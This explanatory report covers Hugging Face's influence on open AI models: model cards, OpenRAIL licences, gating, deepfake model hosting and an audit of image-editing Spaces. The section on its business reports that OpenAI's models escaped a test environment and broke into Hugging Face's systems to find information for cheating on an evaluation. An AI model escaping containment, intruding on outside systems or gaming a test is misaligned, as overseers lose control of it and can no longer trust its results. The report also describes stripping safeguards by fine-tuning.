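# Hugging Face and safety norms for open AI models

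## What is Hugging Face, and what power does it have over open models?

Hugging Face is a New York company that runs the largest website for sharing AI models. The site, known as the Hub, is roughly the AI equivalent of GitHub. Anyone can open an account and upload models or datasets for others to download. The company also writes software for running models, publishes guidance on how to describe and license them, and publicly argues for keeping them freely available. Safety researchers, open-source developers and governments disagree about whether this work has made open models safer or only easier to get.

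### Open-weight models

For practical purposes, a trained model is its weights, a very long list of numbers that are tuned during training and turn an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers who publish weights usually hold back the training code and data, and some add restrictive licence terms, as Meta does with its Llama models. Release ranges from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat apps and paid programming access, then downloadable weights, to weights, data and code with no limits on use.

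Publishing a model's weights has benefits. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone else's server, and speakers of a minority language can adapt a model they could not have afforded to train. Outside researchers can also study the model itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a system near the frontier. One of the paper's many co-authors is from Hugging Face.

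Once users have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot withdraw it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a model that ran only on OpenAI's servers. Outside testers found the new version sycophantic and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same for users of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. Users were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If someone had found a comparable fault in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch.

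Users can also edit their copies. Developers often ship a filter with the weights to catch harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can leave the filter off. Refusals trained into the model are slightly harder to remove, but further training, called fine-tuning, can remove them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that tamper-resistant designs can at best make this onerous. They count thousands of safeguard-stripped models, meaning copies altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. The original developer can't see how these copies are used and has no user account to suspend.

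Useful safety work therefore has to happen mostly before release. Developers can, for instance, leave dangerous material out of the training data, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. But this filtering is not dependable. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which it substantially reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, and another in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies the choice of release channel and the documentation published with the weights as especially important, because nobody can revoke a release. A great many developers release their models through Hugging Face, which also supplies the template for the documentation.

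### From chatbot to main host

Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, three French entrepreneurs living in New York, founded Hugging Face in 2016 and named it after the hugging-face emoji. The company started with chatbots. According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), it then built what people came to call "the GitHub of machine learning", which by the early 2020s was the most widely used platform of its kind among researchers and businesses.

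Part of the pull came from Transformers, a free code library that gives programmers a common way to load and run models from many developers. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Eric Hartford, who makes the open-weight model Dolphin, calling the library "the gatekeeper for model releases." That may slightly overstate its power, since developers can publish weights without it, but a model that Transformers does not support is harder to run and will probably find fewer users.

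*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that the Hub has more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that over 200,000 companies use the platform. The model figure counts uploads, so a model that cost millions to train and an unfinished student exercise each add one to the total.

The business is small beside those numbers. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*, put revenue at roughly $150 million a year, some of it from hosting that the company sells to developers. The site is also an obvious target for attacks because it holds so much of the field's material in one place. Nolan recounted one that brought Hugging Face to wider public notice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, looking for information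 that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face had already gone to the police, not knowing whose models they were.

### Four roles and four kinds of control

Hugging Face hosts files, operates a service that runs models, writes standards and tools, and lobbies governments. Its power over open models varies greatly between these roles.

As a host, Hugging Face can push a model down its listings, ask for gating (a setting that makes users accept terms or request approval before they can download), or take the page down. It cannot remove copies that people have already saved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users but a poor one to motivated people, who can look for a copy uploaded elsewhere. Timing also matters, because taking a model down in its first hour may keep it scarce, while doing so after a month of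 heavy downloading does much less.

Deciding what to remove is also hard. Gorwa and Veale point out that a model is both content and a tool, since it may have memorised unlawful material during training and may be harmless or dangerous depending on who runs it. A moderator can see what is wrong with a photograph by looking at it, but can't do the same with a file of weights. In 2024 they found that the law gave model-hosting sites little guidance, which left Hugging Face to write most of its own rules.

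Hugging Face has more power over Spaces, which are web pages on the Hub where visitors can use a model in their browser while it runs on Hugging Face's machines. The company has nearly as much power over a Space as OpenAI had over GPT-4o, because switching it off ends the service for everyone at once. The exception is a Space built on downloadable weights, because a visitor with the hardware and some skill can run the model at home.

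An early case involved this difference between running a model and handing over the file. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher with a large YouTube following, trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He let it post there over 30,000 times and uploaded it to the Hub as GPT-4chan. Visitors could download it with one click or try it in a playground that ran on the platform's own cloud. Three days later Delangue offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the playground and the one-click deployment, which would have kept casual visitors from using the model but not skilled ones. Staff later blocked access altogether, which stopped new downloads from the Hub but didn't affect copies people already had. According to Gorwa and Veale, the company had no content policy at the time that covered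 such a case.

Hugging Face's third role is to write standards and tools, which influence developers through example and default settings. It promotes model cards, the pages attached to models that describe their training, intended uses, tests and limits, and OpenRAIL, a family of licences that allow use and sharing but forbid listed harmful uses. It can do little to make developers fill in cards honestly or make users obey licences. Still, the company may matter most in this role, because habits that developers pick up from the Hub can shape what they do before they upload a model, and no one can change a release after that.

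As a lobbyist, Hugging Face can only persuade. Nolan reports that in 2026 Delangue joined Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and more than twenty other companies in signing a letter that urged the US government to support open models rather than restrict them. If governments agree, the resulting policy will cover every host of open models, including those with far looser rules than Hugging Face's.

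### "Ethical openness"

Hugging Face set out its own view of these powers in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* in 2023, the year after GPT-4chan. The first contributor listed is Irene Solaiman, who had worked on OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 model. The others include the ethicist Giada Pistilli, the machine-learning researcher Yacine Jernite, and Margaret Mitchell, lead author of the 2019 paper that proposed model cards.

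The contributors first argue that open development spreads power, because it lets many people work on AI that reflects their own needs and values, and lets more of them look for harms. They openly acknowledge that it also means "less risk control". They accept that a host may amplify harm and that the harm often falls hardest on minorities. But they reject an "all-or-nothing" view of release, because a model's effect depends on its context: where it came from, how its developers handled it and how people have used it. They argue that more ways to control sharing would allow more openness with less risk of misuse. They see these controls as a way to make openness sustainable, not as a step towards closing models off.

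Some of Hugging Face's measures are mild. Users can flag a model, dataset or Space for review. A "Not For All Audiences" tag puts a warning in front of violent or sexual material. Staff write model cards for the most-downloaded models and study which models have the worst record of misuse. If users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers stronger responses: lowering its visibility, asking the owner to gate it or make it private, or disabling access.

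Each of these stronger responses comes after the upload, when people may already have downloaded copies, and two of them are requests. The newsletter also sets no level of danger at which a milder response must give way to a stronger one, because staff judge case by case. That discretion has some merit, since a fixed rule would block some legitimate work. When the company blocked GPT-4chan, one user objected that "a model is a tool", and a model that writes hate speech can help researchers build detectors for it. Acting late is tolerable when each copy does a little harm over a long time. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one saved copy might be enough, and the 2023 doctrine barely covers that kind of risk.

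### The sale to Nvidia

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, calculated that the price was roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. In 2025, according to a Financial Times account cited by Forlini, Hugging Face refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia because that would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder. Delangue would not confirm that offer.

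Nvidia has an interest in Hugging Face because people who download a model need chips to run it, and as Nolan notes, those are usually Nvidia's. Portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek told Axios, for *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), that he expects Nvidia to push down prices for models and cloud computing so that more of the money goes to the chipmaker.

Huang promised that the Hub would stay open to models from every builder, that developers would choose their own clouds and chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Delangue spoke to CNBC of an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team" (quoted in Taha 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Hartford expects the incentives of ownership, rather than any plot, to end that neutrality. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of models and data to Hugging Face.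 The Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra told Axios that the purchase will let Nvidia see which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the trade press does.

These promises concern competition. On safety, Huang says only that Nvidia can help improve it, along with reliability and model evaluation. His announcement does not mention the rules on removing or gating models. Nvidia earns more when more people run open models, so it has some reason to keep access restrictions loose. It can also afford moderation that Hugging Face, with $150 million in revenue, could hardly pay for. It is too early to know which will matter more.

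The deal has not closed. On 28 October, Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) said the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. Two weeks later Huang, the deal's main champion, left Nvidia's top post. Delangue then restated his commitment to open-source AI amid doubts about Nvidia's strategy, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. As of 4 December, the companies still aimed to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators cleared it (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

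### How to tell whether a norm works

Since Hugging Face cannot recall a file, most of its claim to have made open models safer has to rest on norms, meaning habits of documenting, licensing and restricting models that developers keep up without being forced to. Crediting a norm with making models safer requires separate evidence that developers adopted it, that people then followed it, and that harm fell as a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that the existence of technical safeguards does not ensure safety, because adoption and implementation vary.

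If a licence forbids using a model for harassment, counting the models on the Hub that carry it shows whether developers adopted it. Finding out whether people follow it means checking whether users keep to the terms and pass them on with altered copies, and whether any developer has ever acted against a breach. To show that the licence reduced harm, a researcher would need evidence of less harassment than there would have been without it, and would have to check that the people it deterred did not just use another model.

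There is less evidence about whether a norm reduces harm than about whether people adopt it. Anyone can count licences with a short program, but nobody has a record of what 18 million users do with files on their own machines. A lack of proof that harm fell therefore doesn't mean that a norm failed, but high adoption figures don't prove that harm fell either.

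## Did its standards for documentation, data and licences take hold?

Hugging Face's standards took hold unevenly. Most models on the Hub now have a model card, and tens of thousands carry an OpenRAIL licence. But developers usually skip the part of the card that deals with risk, and most models have no licence.

### What a model card asks for

Margaret Mitchell was still at Google when she and her colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. The idea draws partly on the nutrition labels on food and the datasheets that come with electronic parts. A card should describe the model and give test results separately for different groups of people, since a good average can hide a bad result for one group.

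Hugging Face's Hub displays the model card, a text file stored with the weights, as each model's front page. If the developer doesn't write one, visitors see a blank page. A machine-readable header lists the licence, the training datasets and the base model (the existing model that the developer started from), and the Hub uses these entries for search. Below the header, the template has headings for intended uses, bias, risks, limitations and test results. Dataset cards work in much the same way, with a section called "Considerations for Using the Data" for social impact, biases and known limitations.

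Developers can ignore most of these standards. Chae, Kim and colleagues point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) that the model card's sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional. A developer can upload a model with no card, or with one that contains only the template's headings.

### The first counts

In July 2022, 39.62% of the Hub's 55,280 models and 28.48% of its 6,758 datasets had cards, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023). Of the 378 model cards the researchers sampled, almost all described the model, but only 0.3% had a section on ethical considerations. One card without such a section was for a model that wrote tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president.

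Three months later, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that 32,111 of 74,970 models (42.8%) had cards. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The team, which included Hugging Face staff, used keywords to check which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
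| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Hugging Face's AutoNLP and AutoTrain tools had written 542 of the 639 environmental sections. These tools train a model for the user and add an emissions figure to its card. A model's limitations are harder for software to describe. Some tools insert a limitations heading followed by a placeholder such as "More information needed", which a keyword search may count as a filled-in section.

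Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a model card increases downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were uploaded, and did the same for 92 similar models that it left unchanged. The first batch of 26 models did no better than the comparison group. Downloads of the second batch of 16 rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads. The result is weak evidence that cards attract users, and it can't show whether people who read a card use the model more safely.

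In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) found 7,433 non-empty dataset cards on Hugging Face in March 2023. Datasets with these cards made up 30.9% of all datasets but 95.0% of downloads. Among them, 86% of the 100 most downloaded had all five recommended sections in their cards, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the cards' text.

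### More cards, little more about risk

By August 2025, 67.04% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models. The median card was about 238 words long. Some of the growth in cards is probably boilerplate. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) cites research showing that cards tend to get shorter within a family of related models and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

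*Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, excluded placeholder text and found far less about risk than Liang and colleagues had reported. Of 456,545 ready-to-use models on the Hub in June 2024, 15.9% had any evaluation in their documentation and 2.2% had anything on risks or limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards and found a similar imbalance. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and computing needs, while over 80% had nothing on how to interpret the model's workings.

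Records of where models come from are patchy too, which matters because a derivative can inherit its parent's flaws and licence terms. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) covers 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets, using data collected in July 2024. Developers named a base model for only 15.4% of the models and a training dataset for 9.9%, though almost every model must have had a training dataset. An OpenAI model with 5.8 million downloads had a nearly empty model card. Another 675 models were listed as their own parent, an error that an automatic check could have caught. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a later count of 1.9 million models, in which the share with a named base model was higher, at 29.6%, but the share with named training data was lower, at 7.1%.

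Percentages for the whole Hub can mislead, because hardly anyone uses most of what is on it and a blank model card on a student's exercise does little harm. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, kept only models with more than 100 downloads, which left 97,940 of 2,942,466. Even among these, they found that the machine-readable information on limitations and responsible use was thin or missing.

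The documentation norm has taken hold most clearly among the 500 most-downloaded models, which Chae and colleagues examined in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% had fields dealing with safety. But many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or the conditions under which its safeguards fail. Within this group, the company predicted how much developers wrote about safety, but a model's popularity did not. Meta and Google tended to write more, and Alibaba's Qwen team less.

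All these cards were voluntary at first. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act now regulates some of the documentation and licensing practices that earlier researchers counted. Chae and colleagues add that the Act's duty to disclose safety risks applies mainly to models above a very high computing threshold, which would exclude most models on the Hub.

### Why developers leave the risks out

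Tang, Li and colleagues interviewed 13 developers of generative models about how they write documentation (*Navigating Uncertainties*, 2025). Some did not know how to test for harm. One left out bias and toxicity because they seemed "way too hard" to measure, while another relied on an ethics team to write that section. Others chose what to document for commercial reasons. A developer at a start-up put efficiency figures first, and one interviewee asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Developers who did put effort into documentation heard little back from users.

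Chakraborti and colleagues found a pattern that fits what the thirteen people said, though so small a group cannot represent the whole Hub. Among 7,092 models with open data and enough technical detail to compare, the odds that risks were documented were about two and a half times as high for models with a reported evaluation as for those without. This is encouraging because it suggests that careful testing and candour go together. But among 789 models entered in Hugging Face's own Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests, each standard-deviation rise in score was associated with a 53.4% fall in the odds that the developer had documented risks.

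The study controlled for model size, team size and several other differences, but it can't prove that competition kept developers from discussing risks. Still, Hugging Face was asking developers to disclose their models' faults while rewarding them for high scores on its leaderboard. Requiring developers to complete the risk section before entering the leaderboard would have been an obvious thing to try.

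### Asking before using people's data

Hugging Face also tried to set an example in how it gathered training data. In 2021 and 2022 it coordinated BigScience, a volunteer research project that built the multilingual language model BLOOM. BigScience set out principles for handling the text used to train the model and worked with some of the organisations that held it. Much of the text came from the open web, and the project did not seek consent from every writer.

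BigCode, a later project with the software company ServiceNow, went further. It built The Stack, a dataset of computer code from projects whose licences allowed wide reuse. Programmers could check whether their code was included and ask for its removal, but code stayed in unless its author heard about the project and objected.

There is little sign that other developers copied the practice of removing opted-out material before training. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees described doing so, but got no useful response to the model card's section on bias and limitations. Another had copyrighted material in the training data and worried about the legal risk of sharing it. Tang and colleagues found that developers in this position often gave only basic facts, such as the dataset's size. The large surveys of the Hub did not count opt-outs, but people can hardly ask a developer to remove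 their work from a dataset the developer has never named, and developers name a dataset for only 7.1% of models.

### How an OpenRAIL licence works

A conventional open-source licence lets people use software for any purpose. A developer who worried about misuse could accept that or keep the model private. OpenRAIL was meant to give developers a third option. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), which Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite co-wrote, explains OpenRAIL's terms.

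The licence first lets anyone use, alter and share the model, including for commercial work. It then lists forbidden uses, which in the version written for BLOOM include breaking the law, harassing or defaming people, spreading verifiable falsehoods, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Finally, it requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to attach the same bans. Otherwise, a user could avoid them by making a small change to the model and releasing it under a new licence.

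BLOOM introduced many developers to licences that ban certain uses in 2022, but the image generator Stable Diffusion did more to spread them. Hobbyists made thousands of variants of it, and its licence required them to keep the bans. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 models under OpenRAIL and closely related licences in September 2022, about 1% of licensed models on the Hub. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24.0%. These licences ranked second by number of models but fourth by downloads.

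The share then fell. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Roughly 79,000 of those, or 12.1%, had a behavioural-use licence. The number had nearly doubled, but the share had halved because developers were adopting ordinary open-source licences faster. In May 2026, *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, a count by the software analyst firm RedMonk, ranked OpenRAIL third, behind the open-source licences Apache and MIT. Almost 70% of the Hub's roughly 2.9 million models had no licence.

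Some prominent developers have tried behavioural-use licences and dropped them. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. The Allen Institute for AI removed use restrictions from its Dolma dataset, which allowed it to release the models trained on Dolma under the Apache licence. Stable Diffusion's developers switched to an open-source licence and later switched back.

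### Are the bans worth having?

Supporters argue that developers often know a model's weak points better than a legislator does and can act sooner. In an example from McDuff and colleagues' 2024 paper, a translation model that makes many mistakes may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical documents, a distinction that is hard to write into a general law. A licence also gives the bans a firmer legal footing than a policy on the developer's website. Chae and colleagues found that Qwen models, 19.2% of their top 500, have a usage policy that neither the model cards nor the licences mention, so a user could reasonably argue in court that they never saw it.

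The licences are weak on enforcement. McDuff and colleagues, who favour them, wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking whether people obey them are "severely lacking" and that courts have not tested the clauses. It is also unclear whether copyright, which requires a human author, protects model weights at all. If it doesn't, a licence that relies on copyright has much less force.

The bans can also be lost when a model is modified, despite the duty to pass them on. Stalnaker and colleagues compared 274,104 pairs of parent and derivative models and found different licences in 24% of them. In 19,435 pairs, the parent had a licence and the derivative had none. Many of these changes are lawful, because licences such as Apache allow them, and none of the ten most common switches involved OpenRAIL. But when a derivative of an OpenRAIL model appears without a licence, the next user sees no bans. Even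 a correct licence tag may not help much, because it names the licence without listing the forbidden uses, and *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found no licence file with 93.4% of the 6,664 models it traced.

Licences can also contradict each other. The GPL, an older open-source licence, forbids adding restrictions to work derived from GPL code, while OpenRAIL requires them. A developer who combines material under both may be unable to satisfy either. Duan, Du and colleagues argue in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* that the lack of a standard approach is causing widespread legal noncompliance among developers, and they propose a new set of licences. Another set could add to the confusion unless it replaced some existing licences.

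Open-source advocates object to OpenRAIL on principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not allow a licence to exclude any field of use, so OpenRAIL's bans disqualify it, however sensible they are. McDuff and colleagues accept that their licences conflict with this definition and present them as an option for developers who want them. RedMonk is less critical and says OpenRAIL shares much of the spirit of permissive licences.

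The bans in these licences probably matter most to companies, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect. Someone who wants to harass a stranger has little reason to read them. Both papers by McDuff and colleagues show that developers wanted such licences, at least for a time, but neither measures whether harmful use fell.

### A default that needed no persuasion

Some older model files can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens them, so attackers can use free downloads to spread malware. Hugging Face responded with safetensors, a file format that stores a model's weights and a description of their layout but cannot carry executable code. Hugging Face made it the default in its Transformers library, so developers saved models in the safer format unless they chose otherwise.

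Chakraborti and colleagues' sample allows a rough comparison between file formats and model cards. Of the same 456,545 models, 140,783 (31%) were in safetensors or GGUF, another format that Hugging Face promotes, while only 2.2% had documentation of risks. Writing about risks takes judgement and may put off users, whereas adopting a file format takes almost no effort. The format also solves a much narrower problem. Safetensors protects the person who downloads a model but not the people whom that person might harm with it, since a model stripped of its safeguards can still be distributed in that format.

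A model with a safe weights file can still be unsafe, because its page can also hold settings and code. In July 2026 the security firm Zafran described flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image generators and similar models that has about seven million downloads a month. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that an attacker could use the flaws to run hidden code on the computer of anyone who loaded a malicious model, despite a check meant to prevent this.

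Hugging Face also scans uploads for malware, but some has still got through. Two months earlier, the same magazine had reported on a malicious repository on the Hub whose name imitated OpenAI's. Hugging Face fixed the Diffusers flaws on 1 May, before Zafran published its account, but the fix protected only people who installed the new version.

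## How well has it controlled access to harmful models?

Hugging Face lets the people who upload models make most decisions about access. The company has stepped in mainly after users, journalists or regulators complained, and its record on sexual deepfakes is poor.

### How gating works

Hugging Face lets a model's owner decide whether to gate it. Its *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends gating models that have commercial restrictions or "dual-use concerns" (the potential to do harm as well as good).

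By default, Hugging Face approves anyone who requests access to a gated model and agrees to share their contact information, according to *Gating Group Collections*, its guide for organisations that gate several models together. Owners who want to choose who gets access have to switch to manual review and accept or reject each person themselves, and anyone they reject cannot ask again.

Manual review can be demanding. In the forum post *Gated Models*, a Stanford group that shares medical models says it requires valid ethics training. But Hugging Face takes no part in such decisions. One user couldn't get Meta's Llama 3.3 on the Hub despite having obtained it through Meta's own site. A reply in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* explained that Meta's employees decide who gets access, and added that other models were available "if you look for them".

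The main weakness of gating is that anyone given access can upload an ungated copy, and the original form then stops only people who haven't found the copy. Owners can withdraw a user's access at any time, but this doesn't delete what the user has already downloaded. Gating probably works best for models like the Stanford models, whose users have careers to protect and little reason to share copies.

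### From GPT-4chan to a policy on consent

Gating doesn't limit access when the owner wants everyone to have the model, as Yannic Kilcher did with GPT-4chan in 2022. Gorwa and Veale quote a graduate student who tried the demo four times with harmless tweets. One response was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Hugging Face's small staff used the model's public discussion page to debate what to do before blocking it. They had no content policy to follow and no moderation department like those of the big social networks.

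A year later, Hugging Face had a written policy. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a "core value", which applied both to what users see on the site and to how models and datasets represent people. By 2025 the policy explicitly banned sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. The company still preferred to let users and owners settle disputes themselves, and said it would intervene "only when necessary".

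Enforcement starts with a user's report. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a model opens a public discussion, where the owner can reply. Staff can then block the model or make it less visible, or they can ask the owner to gate it or make it private.

This procedure works well when a model's owner has been careless, but it works badly for sexual deepfakes, because someone who uploads a model for undressing people is unlikely to agree to hide it. A woman who complains in a public discussion about a model of herself also draws attention to the model, though she can email the company's safety team instead.

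### The models that Civitai banned

In 2025 most of the known deepfake models were on another site, Civitai, which specialises in image generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) used metadata, the descriptive information attached to each model, to examine how far people shared models that produce images of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* reported that all of the roughly 35,000 deepfake models analysed in the study were due to disappear when Civitai banned models of identifiable people.

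Civitai announced that ban in May 2025, under pressure from payment processors. Its users then organised to save the models. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under generic names, so a study of metadata could easily miss them. The reporter identified them using a list of deleted models from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000. About a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months, and the users were still uploading more.

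Hugging Face had some excuse for not spotting these files by name. But Wagner and Cetinic's list included a digital fingerprint for each file, which any exact copy would share. The company could have asked for the list and searched its own files for matches. It did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it planned to moderate the models.

Hugging Face's policy also had a gap, because it banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly ban models that reproduce a real person's likeness. Such a model can have a legitimate use. For example, someone might want the two re-uploaded models of Vladimir Putin for satire. But the vast majority of the re-uploaded models depicted female celebrities, and 404 Media's earlier reporting had shown people using models of this kind to make sexual images.

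Other uploads clearly broke the policy. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models with explicit filenames, and one intended for making sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. That model had been on the site for almost five months. After Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses, the company removed only some of the models and did not ban the prolific uploaders. A spokeswoman said staff were always working to identify such content and asked people to report it, but did not say whether the company looked for it proactively.

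Hugging Face's failure to ban accounts is the hardest part to defend. Judging thousands of badly labelled files is slow, but a few accounts had uploaded much of the material, and Hugging Face already knew which ones.

### What the 2026 audit found

People had to download the Civitai models and run them themselves. Spaces run on Hugging Face's machines, so people can use them without knowing how to run a model. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Spaces for the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

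Researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June 2026, taking up to 100 from each. They then used a language model to look for any checks on inputs or outputs in the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output, and none checked users' prompts or uploaded pictures. A letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) puts the number of these Spaces at nearly 500, so about 15 had a check.

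Next, the researchers tested the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a short, plain request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied.

Finally, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to see what people would ask for. These Spaces did not advertise sexual content, and every visitor got an error message instead of an image while the researchers logged the request. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, which a second language model sorted. The numbers below are calculated from the percentages they report.

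| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women were the targets in 95% (about 622) of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Few of the people targeted were famous, but the researchers could not tell how many were real rather than AI-generated.

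The three tests are not equally reliable. The language model that read the code may have made mistakes, and the code showed only the checks that a Space's author had written, not anything Hugging Face did itself, such as taking Spaces down. The researchers looked at the results of the nine-model test themselves, which avoids the first problem, but the test was small, with one picture and one request per model. It still shows that undressing someone in a picture with a popular model took no special skill.

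The 73% figure needs the most caution. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because they didn't market their Spaces as sexual, but it could as easily be too high for image editing on the site as a whole. Mainstream products such as ChatGPT and Gemini refuse these requests, so people who want them fulfilled have more reason than others to try an unknown Space. Some visitors may also have reworded a request after getting the error message, which removing exact duplicates would not catch. To protect privacy, the researchers kept no account details, so the 789 sexual requests could have come from many people or a few persistent ones. The experiment does establish that an unadvertised tool attracted hundreds of attempts at abuse within a week.

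### Is platform-wide filtering impossible?

According to a WIRED article cited in the Joint Economic Committee's letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. The company reportedly also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

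The second statement is more plausible than it may sound, because each Space is a program that its author wrote, and prompts don't all pass through one point on the site. But Hugging Face doesn't need to read every prompt to find the worst Spaces. On 5 August, AI Forensics, which published the audit, updated its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to describe a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make non-consensual intimate imagery. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. The page gives no error rate, and a Space's author might find ways to fool such a test. Even so, Hugging Face could start by testing the few hundred most popular image tools, have staff check the results, and switch off those confirmed to make such imagery.

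Senator Margaret Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote the letter on 30 July. She asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many offending Spaces the company had found and removed, and whether it had ever tried to filter prompts or outputs. She also asked how someone depicted in such an image could notify the company. Answers were due by 20 August.

Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, had referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. Neither Hugging Face's answers to Hassan nor any outcome of the French referral appears to be public.

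The written rules don't seem to have changed either. *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, a commercial service that tracks companies' terms, recorded no change between 22 August and 21 October 2026, and the policy was still dated April 2025. Hugging Face may have enforced the policy more strictly in the meantime, which would matter more than new wording because the policy already prohibited this imagery.

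### What the law requires of a host

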